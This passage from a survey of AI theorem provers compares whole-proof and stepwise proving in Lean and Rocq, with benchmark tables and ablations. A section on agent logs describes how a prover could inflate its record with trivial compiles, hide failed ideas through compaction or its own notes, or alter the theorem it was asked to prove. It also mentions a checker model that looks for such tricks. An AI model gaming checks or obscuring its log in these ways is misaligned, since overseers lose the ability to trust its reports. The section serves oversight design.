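5. The model receives the script up to that node, with the proof state added as a comment, and writes the rest of the proof. Lean runs the result, and the process continues from step 2.

In the script for n + k ≤ m + k that wrongly ends with `exact h₀`, the program keeps the first three tactics and adds their states to the tree. If the search resumes after `rw`, the model's input includes the goal n + k ≤ m + k and the hypothesis `k_ih`, which it previously had to predict. The search can also return to an earlier node, which matters if the opening tactics were valid but unhelpful.

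Finished proofs are too rare to guide the choice of node, so RMaxTS gives itself a reward of 1 whenever a continuation adds at least one new state to the tree, and 0 otherwise. At each node, it either moves to a child or writes a new continuation from there, picking the option with the highest score:

W / N + √(2 ln N_total / N)

Here N is the number of times the search has taken the option, W is the reward it has collected from that option, and N_total is the sum of N over the options at that node. The first term favours options that have led to new states, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. All the counts give less weight to older visits, so a visit from 100 turns ago counts about 37% as much as the latest. Otherwise old successes would make a branch look better than it is, because new states get harder to find as the tree grows.

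This bonus rewards new proof states, whether or not they bring the proof closer to completion. Opening with `exfalso` or copying `h₀` under a new name would earn it. But a continuation earns at most 1 however many new states it adds, so 20 idle steps earn no more than a single one. The bonus also only directs the search. Xin and colleagues had trained the model on whether Lean accepted its proofs, so useless new states waste some computation but don't teach the model to produce more of them.

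The next table compares RMaxTS with independent sampling from the same model on miniF2F's test problems.

| Model outputs per problem | Independent scripts | RMaxTS |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% ± 0.7 | 55.0% ± 0.7 |
| 25,600 | 58.4% ± 0.6 | 59.6% ± 0.6 |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The search made no difference with the smallest budget and solved about six more problems with the largest. At the largest budget, the score fell to 61.1% when Xin and colleagues removed the bonus, and also when they kept the bonus but stopped showing the model the proof state. Each loss is about four problems, and these large runs have no error bars. The model's best score, 63.5%, came from doubling the budget and mixing two kinds of prompt. Independent sampling with those changes reached 61.1%, so the search contributed 2.4 points.

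### Agents with a Lean workspace

An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a library search or the Lean compiler, while it works on a proof. AxProverBase, built by Requena and colleagues, uses a general-purpose model with no training for the task. A fixed program compiles everything the model proposes. If the code fails to compile, the model gets the error messages. If it compiles but contains `sorry`, the model gets the goal at each gap. A complete proof goes to a second model, which checks that the theorem hasn't changed and looks for tricks that the automatic checks missed.

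AxProverBase therefore can't choose when to compile, only how much to write first. If it writes just `induction k` with `sorry` in both cases, it gets back the same two goals as a stepwise prover. If it writes all four tactics, it works like a whole-proof prover with repair.

Requena and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. Revising proofs after feedback helped most, followed by memory, and searching the library and the web helped least. Memory worked best when the model kept its own notes on what it had learned. With these notes it proved about 7% more theorems, at 20% lower cost, than when it was given its last five attempts in full.

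An earlier system, Ax-Prover, let the agent decide when to get feedback from Lean. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained in two environments. In one, the model submits a proof or disproof, reads the compiler's output and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it edits files and runs commands, and can at any point query Lean's language server, the program that supplies goals and errors to a code editor. At the end, a version of SafeVerify checks the target theorems. Mistral AI describes no separate reward for inspecting goals or completing intermediate steps.

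Leanstral 1.5 solved every problem in the miniF2F validation and test sets. On PutnamBench, with eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens, 493 with 1 million tokens and 587 with 4 million. In one long proof about the running time of a data structure, it used 2.7 million tokens and compacted its context 22 times, replacing earlier material with a shorter version to make room.

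### The current standings

These are the strongest published PutnamBench results for the systems above and a few competitors. Hilbert is a prover that repeatedly splits goals into smaller ones.

| Prover | Problems solved | Reported budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 672 (100%) | Repeated runs with rising spending limits |
| Goedel-Architect, with proofs in ordinary language | 597 (88.8%) | 4 attempts |
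| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 (87.4%) | 8 attempts of up to 4 million tokens |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 (86.3%) | Up to 10 days on one H20 chip, or the equivalent |
| Goedel-Architect alone | 508 (75.6%) | 1 attempt with up to 16 revisions |
| Hilbert | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts |
| AxProverBase | 54.7% | 1 attempt |

"Attempt" means different things in different rows. Rute (2026) explained on the Lean community's chat that some developers count every call to a model, while others count one run of an agent as a single attempt even if it makes thousands of calls. Hilbert and Aleph Prover use similar methods and similarly large amounts of computation but report very different numbers of attempts.

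Aleph Prover has solved all of PutnamBench, so comparing the leading systems now requires harder problems. A newer benchmark on Lean's website, lean-eval, collects difficult theorems, most of which already have proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A program checks submissions only for correctness, so readable proofs earn no extra credit. In late November 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 264 problems solved, including John Milnor's famous result that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist.

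### When the agent decides what to check

A stepwise search records a result for every tactic it tries, but when an agent chooses when to compile, its record depends on its working habits as well as on the mathematics. The number of checks also varies widely. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph Prover's successful PutnamBench proofs took from 4 to 37,061 calls to Lean.

This makes simple statistics about the checks misleading. Suppose three agents produce the same proof of n + k ≤ m + k:

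- The first compiles after every line, leaving `sorry` for the rest. Lean rejects `exact h₀` before accepting `exact k_ih`, so four of its five checks succeed.
- The second makes the same mistake in its private reasoning, corrects it there and compiles only the finished script. Its one check succeeds.
- The third works like the first but also compiles an unchanged file 15 more times, so 19 of its 20 checks succeed.

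If an overseer rewarded the share of checks that succeed, these agents would score 80%, 100% and 95%. The reward would encourage agents to compile trivial changes often and risky ones rarely, which would make the log less useful for finding mistakes.

A long stretch without a check is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have been confident or may have kept building on an error. The overseer needs the original log, since a compacted context can hide more of the history, and an agent's own notes, like those in AxProverBase, may omit a failed idea that would have explained a later one.

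An agent that edits files can also change definitions or the theorem itself, so the log has to include these edits. The program that runs a stepwise search normally keeps the theorem fixed.

The overseer can still check more often than the agent does. If the system saves every version of the file, the overseer can compile each one later. The log may also show which goals the agent inspected and which library theorems it looked up, information that a record of tactics alone wouldn't contain. But if the agent considered `induction n` and dropped the idea before writing any code, the overseer can learn about it only from the agent's reasoning, if the system saved that reasoning.

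## Which regime proves more, and at what cost?

The same agent proves almost the same number of theorems whether it writes whole proofs or single tactics, but it uses fewer resources when writing whole proofs. Comparisons between separately trained provers sometimes show much larger gaps, but these are hard to attribute to the regime because the provers also differ in their models, training data and budgets.

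### Why most comparisons mislead

Kim and Yun compared their provers with earlier systems in one table. These four rows are all for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Prover | How it works | Budget | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | Whole proofs | 64 | 56.7% ± 0.2 |
| STP with tactic rewards | Whole proofs | 64 | 59.2% ± 0.5 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Stepwise search | 4 × 32 × 600 | 58.5% ± 0.9 |
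| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with RMaxTS | Cuts and resumes scripts | 3,200 | 55.0% ± 0.7 |

Kim and Yun explain in their caption that the 64 for whole-proof generation counts complete scripts, while the 4 × 32 × 600 for stepwise proving is a limit on search. Comparing 64 with the product, 76,800, therefore does not show that whole-proof generation needs about one-thousandth of the budget. *MathAdv* gives the usual reading of the three factors: 4 independent searches, 32 tactics at each expansion, and up to 600 expansions per search.

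The true gap is smaller, because each script contains many tactics. If the average script has 20, 64 scripts contain 1,280, and the search may try 76,800, or 60 times as many. The gap is smaller still for a prover that reasons before it writes. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 averages 6,752 tokens per attempt when it reasons first, so 64 attempts would take about 430,000 tokens. If a tactic averages 15 tokens, the search's 76,800 tactics would take about 1.2 million, less than three times as many.

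Converting everything to one unit still favours one side, depending on the unit chosen. Suppose two provers find the same 20-tactic proof without a mistake. Each tactic takes 15 tokens to write, and the theorem and each later proof state take 500 tokens apiece to read.

| Measure | Whole-proof prover | Stepwise prover |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 300 |
| Tokens read | 500 | 10,000 |
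| Calls to the proof assistant | 1 | 20 |

On a 20-tactic proof, the stepwise prover makes 20 times as many model calls as the whole-proof prover but writes the same number of tokens. If the fifth tactic is wrong, the whole-proof prover writes 15 more tactics that probably won't help, while the stepwise prover wastes only the fifth.

*MathAdv* lists the accuracy of 14 systems in a single column, although their budgets differed widely. InternLM2.5-StepProver had one search of up to 3,200 tactics, while the first Goedel-Prover had 32 scripts, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had 128, and DeepSeek-R1 had 16. The model matters too. With the same search limit, an older InternLM model solved 13.1% of the problems and InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 10.3%.

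*MathAdv* also includes a better-controlled test. Two general-purpose models got a fixed number of samples per problem, used either for independent attempts or for sequences of up to three attempts with Lean's error messages in between. Feedback raised GPT-5.4's score from 9.1% to 13.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%. This is evidence that feedback helps, but both models wrote complete proofs throughout, so it doesn't show whether working in smaller steps would have been better.

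### One agent, two step sizes

In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating step size. They built one agent for Rocq, varied how much of the proof it could write at a time, and tested it on 280 lemmas about C programs. Of these, 200 came from SV-COMP, a software verification competition, and 80 from Verker, a collection of proofs about Linux kernel code. The agent ran on either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-6 Sol, without extra training.

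The agent edits a proof script with a tool that keeps the first n lines, discards the rest and adds new text. In stepwise mode, each edit can add only one tactic. In whole-proof mode, the agent is instructed to try to finish the proof with every edit. Rocq checks the script after each edit and returns the new proof state or, if a tactic failed, that tactic and the state at that point. In both modes, the agent can also inspect earlier states, search for lemmas and read the source file.

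One lemma shows how the agent uses this feedback. A program has checked that every array entry before position i fits in 32 bits, and a separate hypothesis covers position i itself. The task is to prove the same for a position i₁ ≤ i. The agent first applied the fact about earlier positions, which left the goal i₁ < i. It couldn't prove this because i₁ might equal i, so it went back and split the proof into the cases i₁ < i and i₁ = i. The fact about earlier positions proved the first case, and the hypothesis about position i proved the second.

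Afonso and colleagues gave each attempt a budget of 200,000 non-cached tokens, which exclude text the model can reuse from earlier in the conversation. They did not budget by calls to the model because that would have favoured whole-proof mode. They also capped each attempt at 5 million total tokens and 30 minutes. In the table, costs and times are averages per lemma.

| Lemmas and model | Solved: whole-proof | Solved: stepwise | Cost: whole-proof | Cost: stepwise | Time: whole-proof | Time: stepwise |
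|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP (200), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 113 | 111 | $0.352 | $0.516 | 895 s | 747 s |
| SV-COMP (200), GPT-6 Sol | 120 | 119 | $0.084 | $0.090 | 229 s | 230 s |
| Verker (80), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 34 | $0.970 | $1.177 | 1,007 s | 727 s |
| Verker (80), GPT-6 Sol | 48 | 46 | $0.182 | $0.288 | 420 s | 391 s |

Across the four rows, whole-proof mode succeeded 312 times out of 560 and stepwise mode 310 times. They solved mostly the same lemmas, with only 12 successes unique to whole-proof mode and 10 to stepwise mode. The choice of model mattered far more on Verker, where GPT-6 Sol solved 17 more lemmas than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in whole-proof mode and 12 more in stepwise mode.

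Whole-proof mode was cheaper in every row, by between 7% and 37%, because the agent needed fewer turns to write the same amount of proof. It wasn't always faster. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it took 20% longer on SV-COMP and 39% longer on Verker. This may be because the agent backtracked more often, about 11 times per lemma on Verker compared with 6 in stepwise mode.

In another experiment, Afonso and colleagues replaced the reasoning that the agent normally writes before each action with a separate planning tool. With GPT-6 Sol, whole-proof mode then solved 113 SV-COMP lemmas and 43 Verker lemmas, while stepwise mode solved 115 and 40. Again, neither mode clearly solved more, but whole-proof mode cost 37% less on SV-COMP and 52% less on Verker.

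### What happens when the agent has to start over

In whole-proof mode, the agent could inspect proof states and repair the faulty part of a script while keeping the rest, so it was not sampling scripts blindly. With GPT-6 Sol, it requested a proof state 206 times over the 200 SV-COMP lemmas, which made up for some of the feedback missing in this mode. It made only 6 such requests in stepwise mode, where it received the state after every tactic anyway.

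Preventing the prover from keeping the valid opening of a proof hurt results far more than changing the step size. Afonso and colleagues made whole-proof mode restart the proof after every failed edit. With GPT-6 Sol, the number of solved lemmas fell from 120 to 81 on SV-COMP and from 48 to 24 on Verker, while the cost per lemma more than doubled on both. The SV-COMP total was even lower than the 94 lemmas that AutoRocq, an earlier agent that proposes individual tactics, solved with the same model.

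This resembles the difference between repairing a script and sampling a new one, except that sampling doesn't require carrying a long conversation from one script to the next. The restart experiment doesn't show how many lemmas sampling would have solved on the same budget.

The proofs were also fairly short. The SV-COMP proofs that both modes found averaged 11 to 15 tactics, and at least 93% had no more than 25. A wrong step near the start of a proof hundreds of lines long would waste much more text. The Verker proofs were longer, averaging 17 to 30 tactics, but there stepwise mode did better with one model and worse with the other.

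Afonso and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes their output less random, but they report no repeated runs, so differences of one to three lemmas could easily be chance. Nobody knows how many of the lemmas are provable, though earlier systems had solved 88 of the 200 from SV-COMP. The comparison is fairer because there were no published proofs for the models to memorize. Memorization would probably have helped whole-proof mode more.

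### A stepwise prover ahead on unfamiliar mathematics

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, this time between separate provers. Its benchmark, OptBench, contains 400 undergraduate problems about mathematical optimization, built from an existing Lean library. They cover multivariable calculus, convex functions, and steps in proofs that an algorithm converges. Most provers have trained mainly on competition mathematics, where these topics are rare.

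| Prover | Regime | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2 (7B) | Stepwise | 13.25% | 32.00% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | Whole-proof | not reported | 14.25% | 18.75% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | Whole-proof | not reported | 12.50% | 19.75% |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | Whole-proof | not reported | 5.75% | 10.75% |

The stepwise prover, which had no special training in optimization at this point, solved 128 problems with 32 searches. The best whole-proof prover solved 79 with 256 scripts.

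Li and colleagues give two reasons. First, a prover's early choices are more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar material, and a whole-proof prover can't recover from them. Second, the problems use newly introduced definitions. A stepwise prover can unfold a definition and inspect the resulting goal before looking for a suitable lemma, whereas a whole-proof prover has to predict what the unfolded goal will look like.

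Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them from differences in budget and training. Li and colleagues report that each expansion produced four tactics, but not how many expansions a search could make. If the limit was 600, as for InternLM2.5-StepProver, 32 searches could try 76,800 tactics, while 256 scripts of 20 tactics each would contain 5,120. But if the whole-proof provers generated long reasoning before each script, they may have used more tokens than the search did.

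More sampling might have closed the gap, though slowly. Goedel-Prover-V2 gained 7.25 points when the number of scripts rose eightfold, or about 2.4 points per doubling. At that rate it would need about 8,600 scripts per problem to reach 32%, and each doubling usually adds less as the easier problems run out.

Training is the more serious complication, because different teams had trained the four provers on different problems. In Li and colleagues' own results, two rounds of expert iteration, using library theorems, textbooks and translated exercises, raised the stepwise prover from 32% to 50% with the same number of attempts. That 18-point gain is larger than the 12-point gap between the regimes. Li and colleagues didn't give the whole-proof provers the same training, which might have helped those provers just as much.

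The style of the training data mattered as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues trained the stepwise prover directly on Lean versions of two relevant textbooks, it did worse on OptBench than before. They suggest that it learned to imitate the textbooks' style, writing valid tactics that did little to advance its own proofs. It benefited more from proofs it had found itself.

One of their examples doesn't fit the explanation about definitions well. The theorem is that if a linear map sends different inputs to different outputs, then it sends only zero to zero. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 unfolded the definitions and proved this at length, while OptProver, the stepwise prover after training, used a library theorem in one line. Here the whole-proof prover handled the definitions well, and the stepwise prover's advantage was in using the library, which it may have learned from training on library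 theorems.

The Lean version may also have favoured the stepwise prover, because the tests ran in Lean 4.10.0 and DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9.0. If a lemma's name changes between versions, a stepwise prover receives the error and can try something else, but a single outdated name can make a whole script fail. That would be a real benefit of feedback, but unrelated to optimization.

### Training a stepwise prover to avoid dead ends

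After expert iteration, Li and colleagues used the failed steps recorded during the search. They sorted tactics into three groups: those on a completed proof, those that Lean rejected, and "stagnant" ones, which Lean accepted but which led to no proof before the search ran out of budget. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. In each pair, the better answer was the tactic on the successful proof, and the worse was a rejected or stagnant tactic from the same state.

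Their example of a stagnant tactic comes from this inequality, where all the uᵢ and vᵢ are positive:

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0.

The tactic splits the sum into Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ) and Σ vᵢ. Lean accepts the split, and the prover easily shows that the second sum is positive. But the first sum can be negative. For example, each of its terms is −1 when uᵢ = vᵢ = 1. The prover therefore can't finish by showing that both sums are at least 0.

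Ordinary preference training raised the score from 50.00% to 52.00%, and accounting for stagnant tactics raised it to 53.50%, which is six more problems solved. Li and colleagues also tried a version of preference training that gives less weight to tokens to which the original model gave a low probability. There, accounting for stagnant tactics raised the score from 54.25% to 55.25%, or four more problems. These gains are small and have no error bars.

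Some stagnant tactics might have led to a proof with more search, as with GPT-f's negative labels. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the prover to prefer the route that worked within the budget.

### Single steps against complete theorems

A prover that can complete most of the steps in a proof but rarely the whole could benefit from better ways of splitting and checking proofs. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models prove single steps and complete exercises. It broke the textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 "gaps". For each gap, the model had to prove one step of the solution, given the facts available at that point. The models had eight attempts at each gap and eight at each complete exercise.

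On the full set, three specialized whole-proof provers solved 32% to 35% of the gaps but only 3% to 4% of the exercises. Xie and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on a smaller sample of 280 gaps and the exercises they came from, which the next table covers.

| Model | Single steps | Complete exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | 39.29% | 7.14% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 39.64% | 5.71% |
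| Kimina-Prover (8B) | 35.71% | 4.29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.50% | 5.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86% | 13.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.86% | 21.43% |

A model that does better on individual steps doesn't necessarily prove more theorems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better than Goedel-Prover-V2 on steps but solved fewer complete exercises. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 50% more exercises.

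Compounding errors explain part of the drop. With one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.29% of the gaps. The median exercise in the full set has seven gaps. If success on each gap were independent, the chance of proving all seven would be 0.7929⁷, or about 20%. The model's actual score with one attempt was 13%.

The same calculation for Goedel-Prover-V2 gives 0.2974⁷, or about 0.02%, but the prover solved 4%. The gaps clearly aren't independent, since an easy exercise tends to have easy steps. A prover also doesn't have to follow the textbook's proof. On the full set, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved on average only 75% of the gaps in the exercises it proved as a whole, so it must have proved some of those exercises in a different way.

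Xie and colleagues point out that the two tasks are not equivalent. When filling a gap, the model gets the earlier results of the textbook solution as premises and a target that is already chosen. For a complete exercise, it has to find the intermediate claims and fit them together itself. A stepwise search has to do this too, because the proof state doesn't show what to aim for next.

All the models generated whole Lean proofs for both tasks, so *ProofGap* doesn't test stepwise provers. It does show how much partial success can be missed when a proof is only marked as passing or failing. Goedel-Prover-V2 could prove at least one gap in 78% of the exercises it failed to prove, and at least half the gaps in 23%. It could prove three-quarters or more in only 5%, so few of the failures were close to complete.

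### How whole-proof success grows with more samples

A whole-proof prover can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt independently produces a correct proof with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one script succeeds | 32 scripts | 256 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |

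Extra samples help most with problems that the prover can already solve occasionally. Once it has solved those, the number of solved problems levels off, and the rest need either far more samples or a different method.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues measured such curves on 85 PutnamBench problems, with up to 256 scripts per problem from two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2. They calculated computation as the model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it wrote. Taking fewer samples from the better prover was the better use of computation. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 20% of the problems at 9.66 million units per problem, while the 32-billion-parameter model solved 40% at 8.15 million. If they counted parameters in billions, this is about 1.2 million tokens per problem for the smaller model and 255,000 for the larger one.

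This comparison favours the larger model, because the 85 problems were chosen from those it had already solved in an earlier test. The smaller model's own curve doesn't have this bias. Even with 256 scripts per problem, the smaller model solved only 23 of the 85.

Splitting the problems into lemmas helped the smaller model much more than additional scripts did. In Rögnvaldsson and colleagues' system, a general-purpose model planned the lemmas and the same prover wrote the Lean proofs. The system solved up to 48 of the 85 problems. Averaged over the budgets they tested, its solve rate was 88% higher than that of whole-proof sampling from the same prover. The prover still wrote a complete script for each lemma, so the gain came from checking intermediate results and didn't require checking every tactic.

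Splitting also has diminishing returns. With a fixed number of attempts per lemma, using 28% more computation (28.5 million units instead of 22.3 million) raised the solve rate on the 43 test problems from 41.8% to 44.0%, or about one more problem.

These costs exclude the time Lean spends checking proofs, which Rögnvaldsson and colleagues treat as negligible. That is reasonable when each script contains thousands of tokens of reasoning and needs only one check, but leaving it out would understate the cost of a stepwise search that calls Lean after every short tactic. Milikic and colleagues found that during training, checking can take a lot of time even for whole proofs.

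### From inference to training

There is now fairly direct evidence about inference, meaning how a finished model is used, for capable general-purpose models that can see errors and keep the valid part of their work. Such a model finds about as many proofs whether it writes one tactic or many at a time, and writing many is cheaper. The comparison doesn't cover small specialized provers, which may be worse at predicting proof states or using error messages. *OptProver* suggests that feedback after each tactic could matter more for them on unfamiliar material.

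This result is little evidence of which regime is better for training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol had learned to write code and use tools before Afonso and colleagues changed the step size. Training in one regime could produce a better prover, because the regime affects which proofs the model finds and which successes and failures it learns from. Kim and Yun's small gains from tactic rewards don't show which regime is better either, since their provers wrote whole proofs with and without those rewards.

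A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on whole proofs and the other on single tactics, using the same problems and the same amount of computation, including time spent in Lean. None of these experiments does this. The test would also need to give both trained models the same amount of computation at test time, since a better search could otherwise be mistaken for better training.
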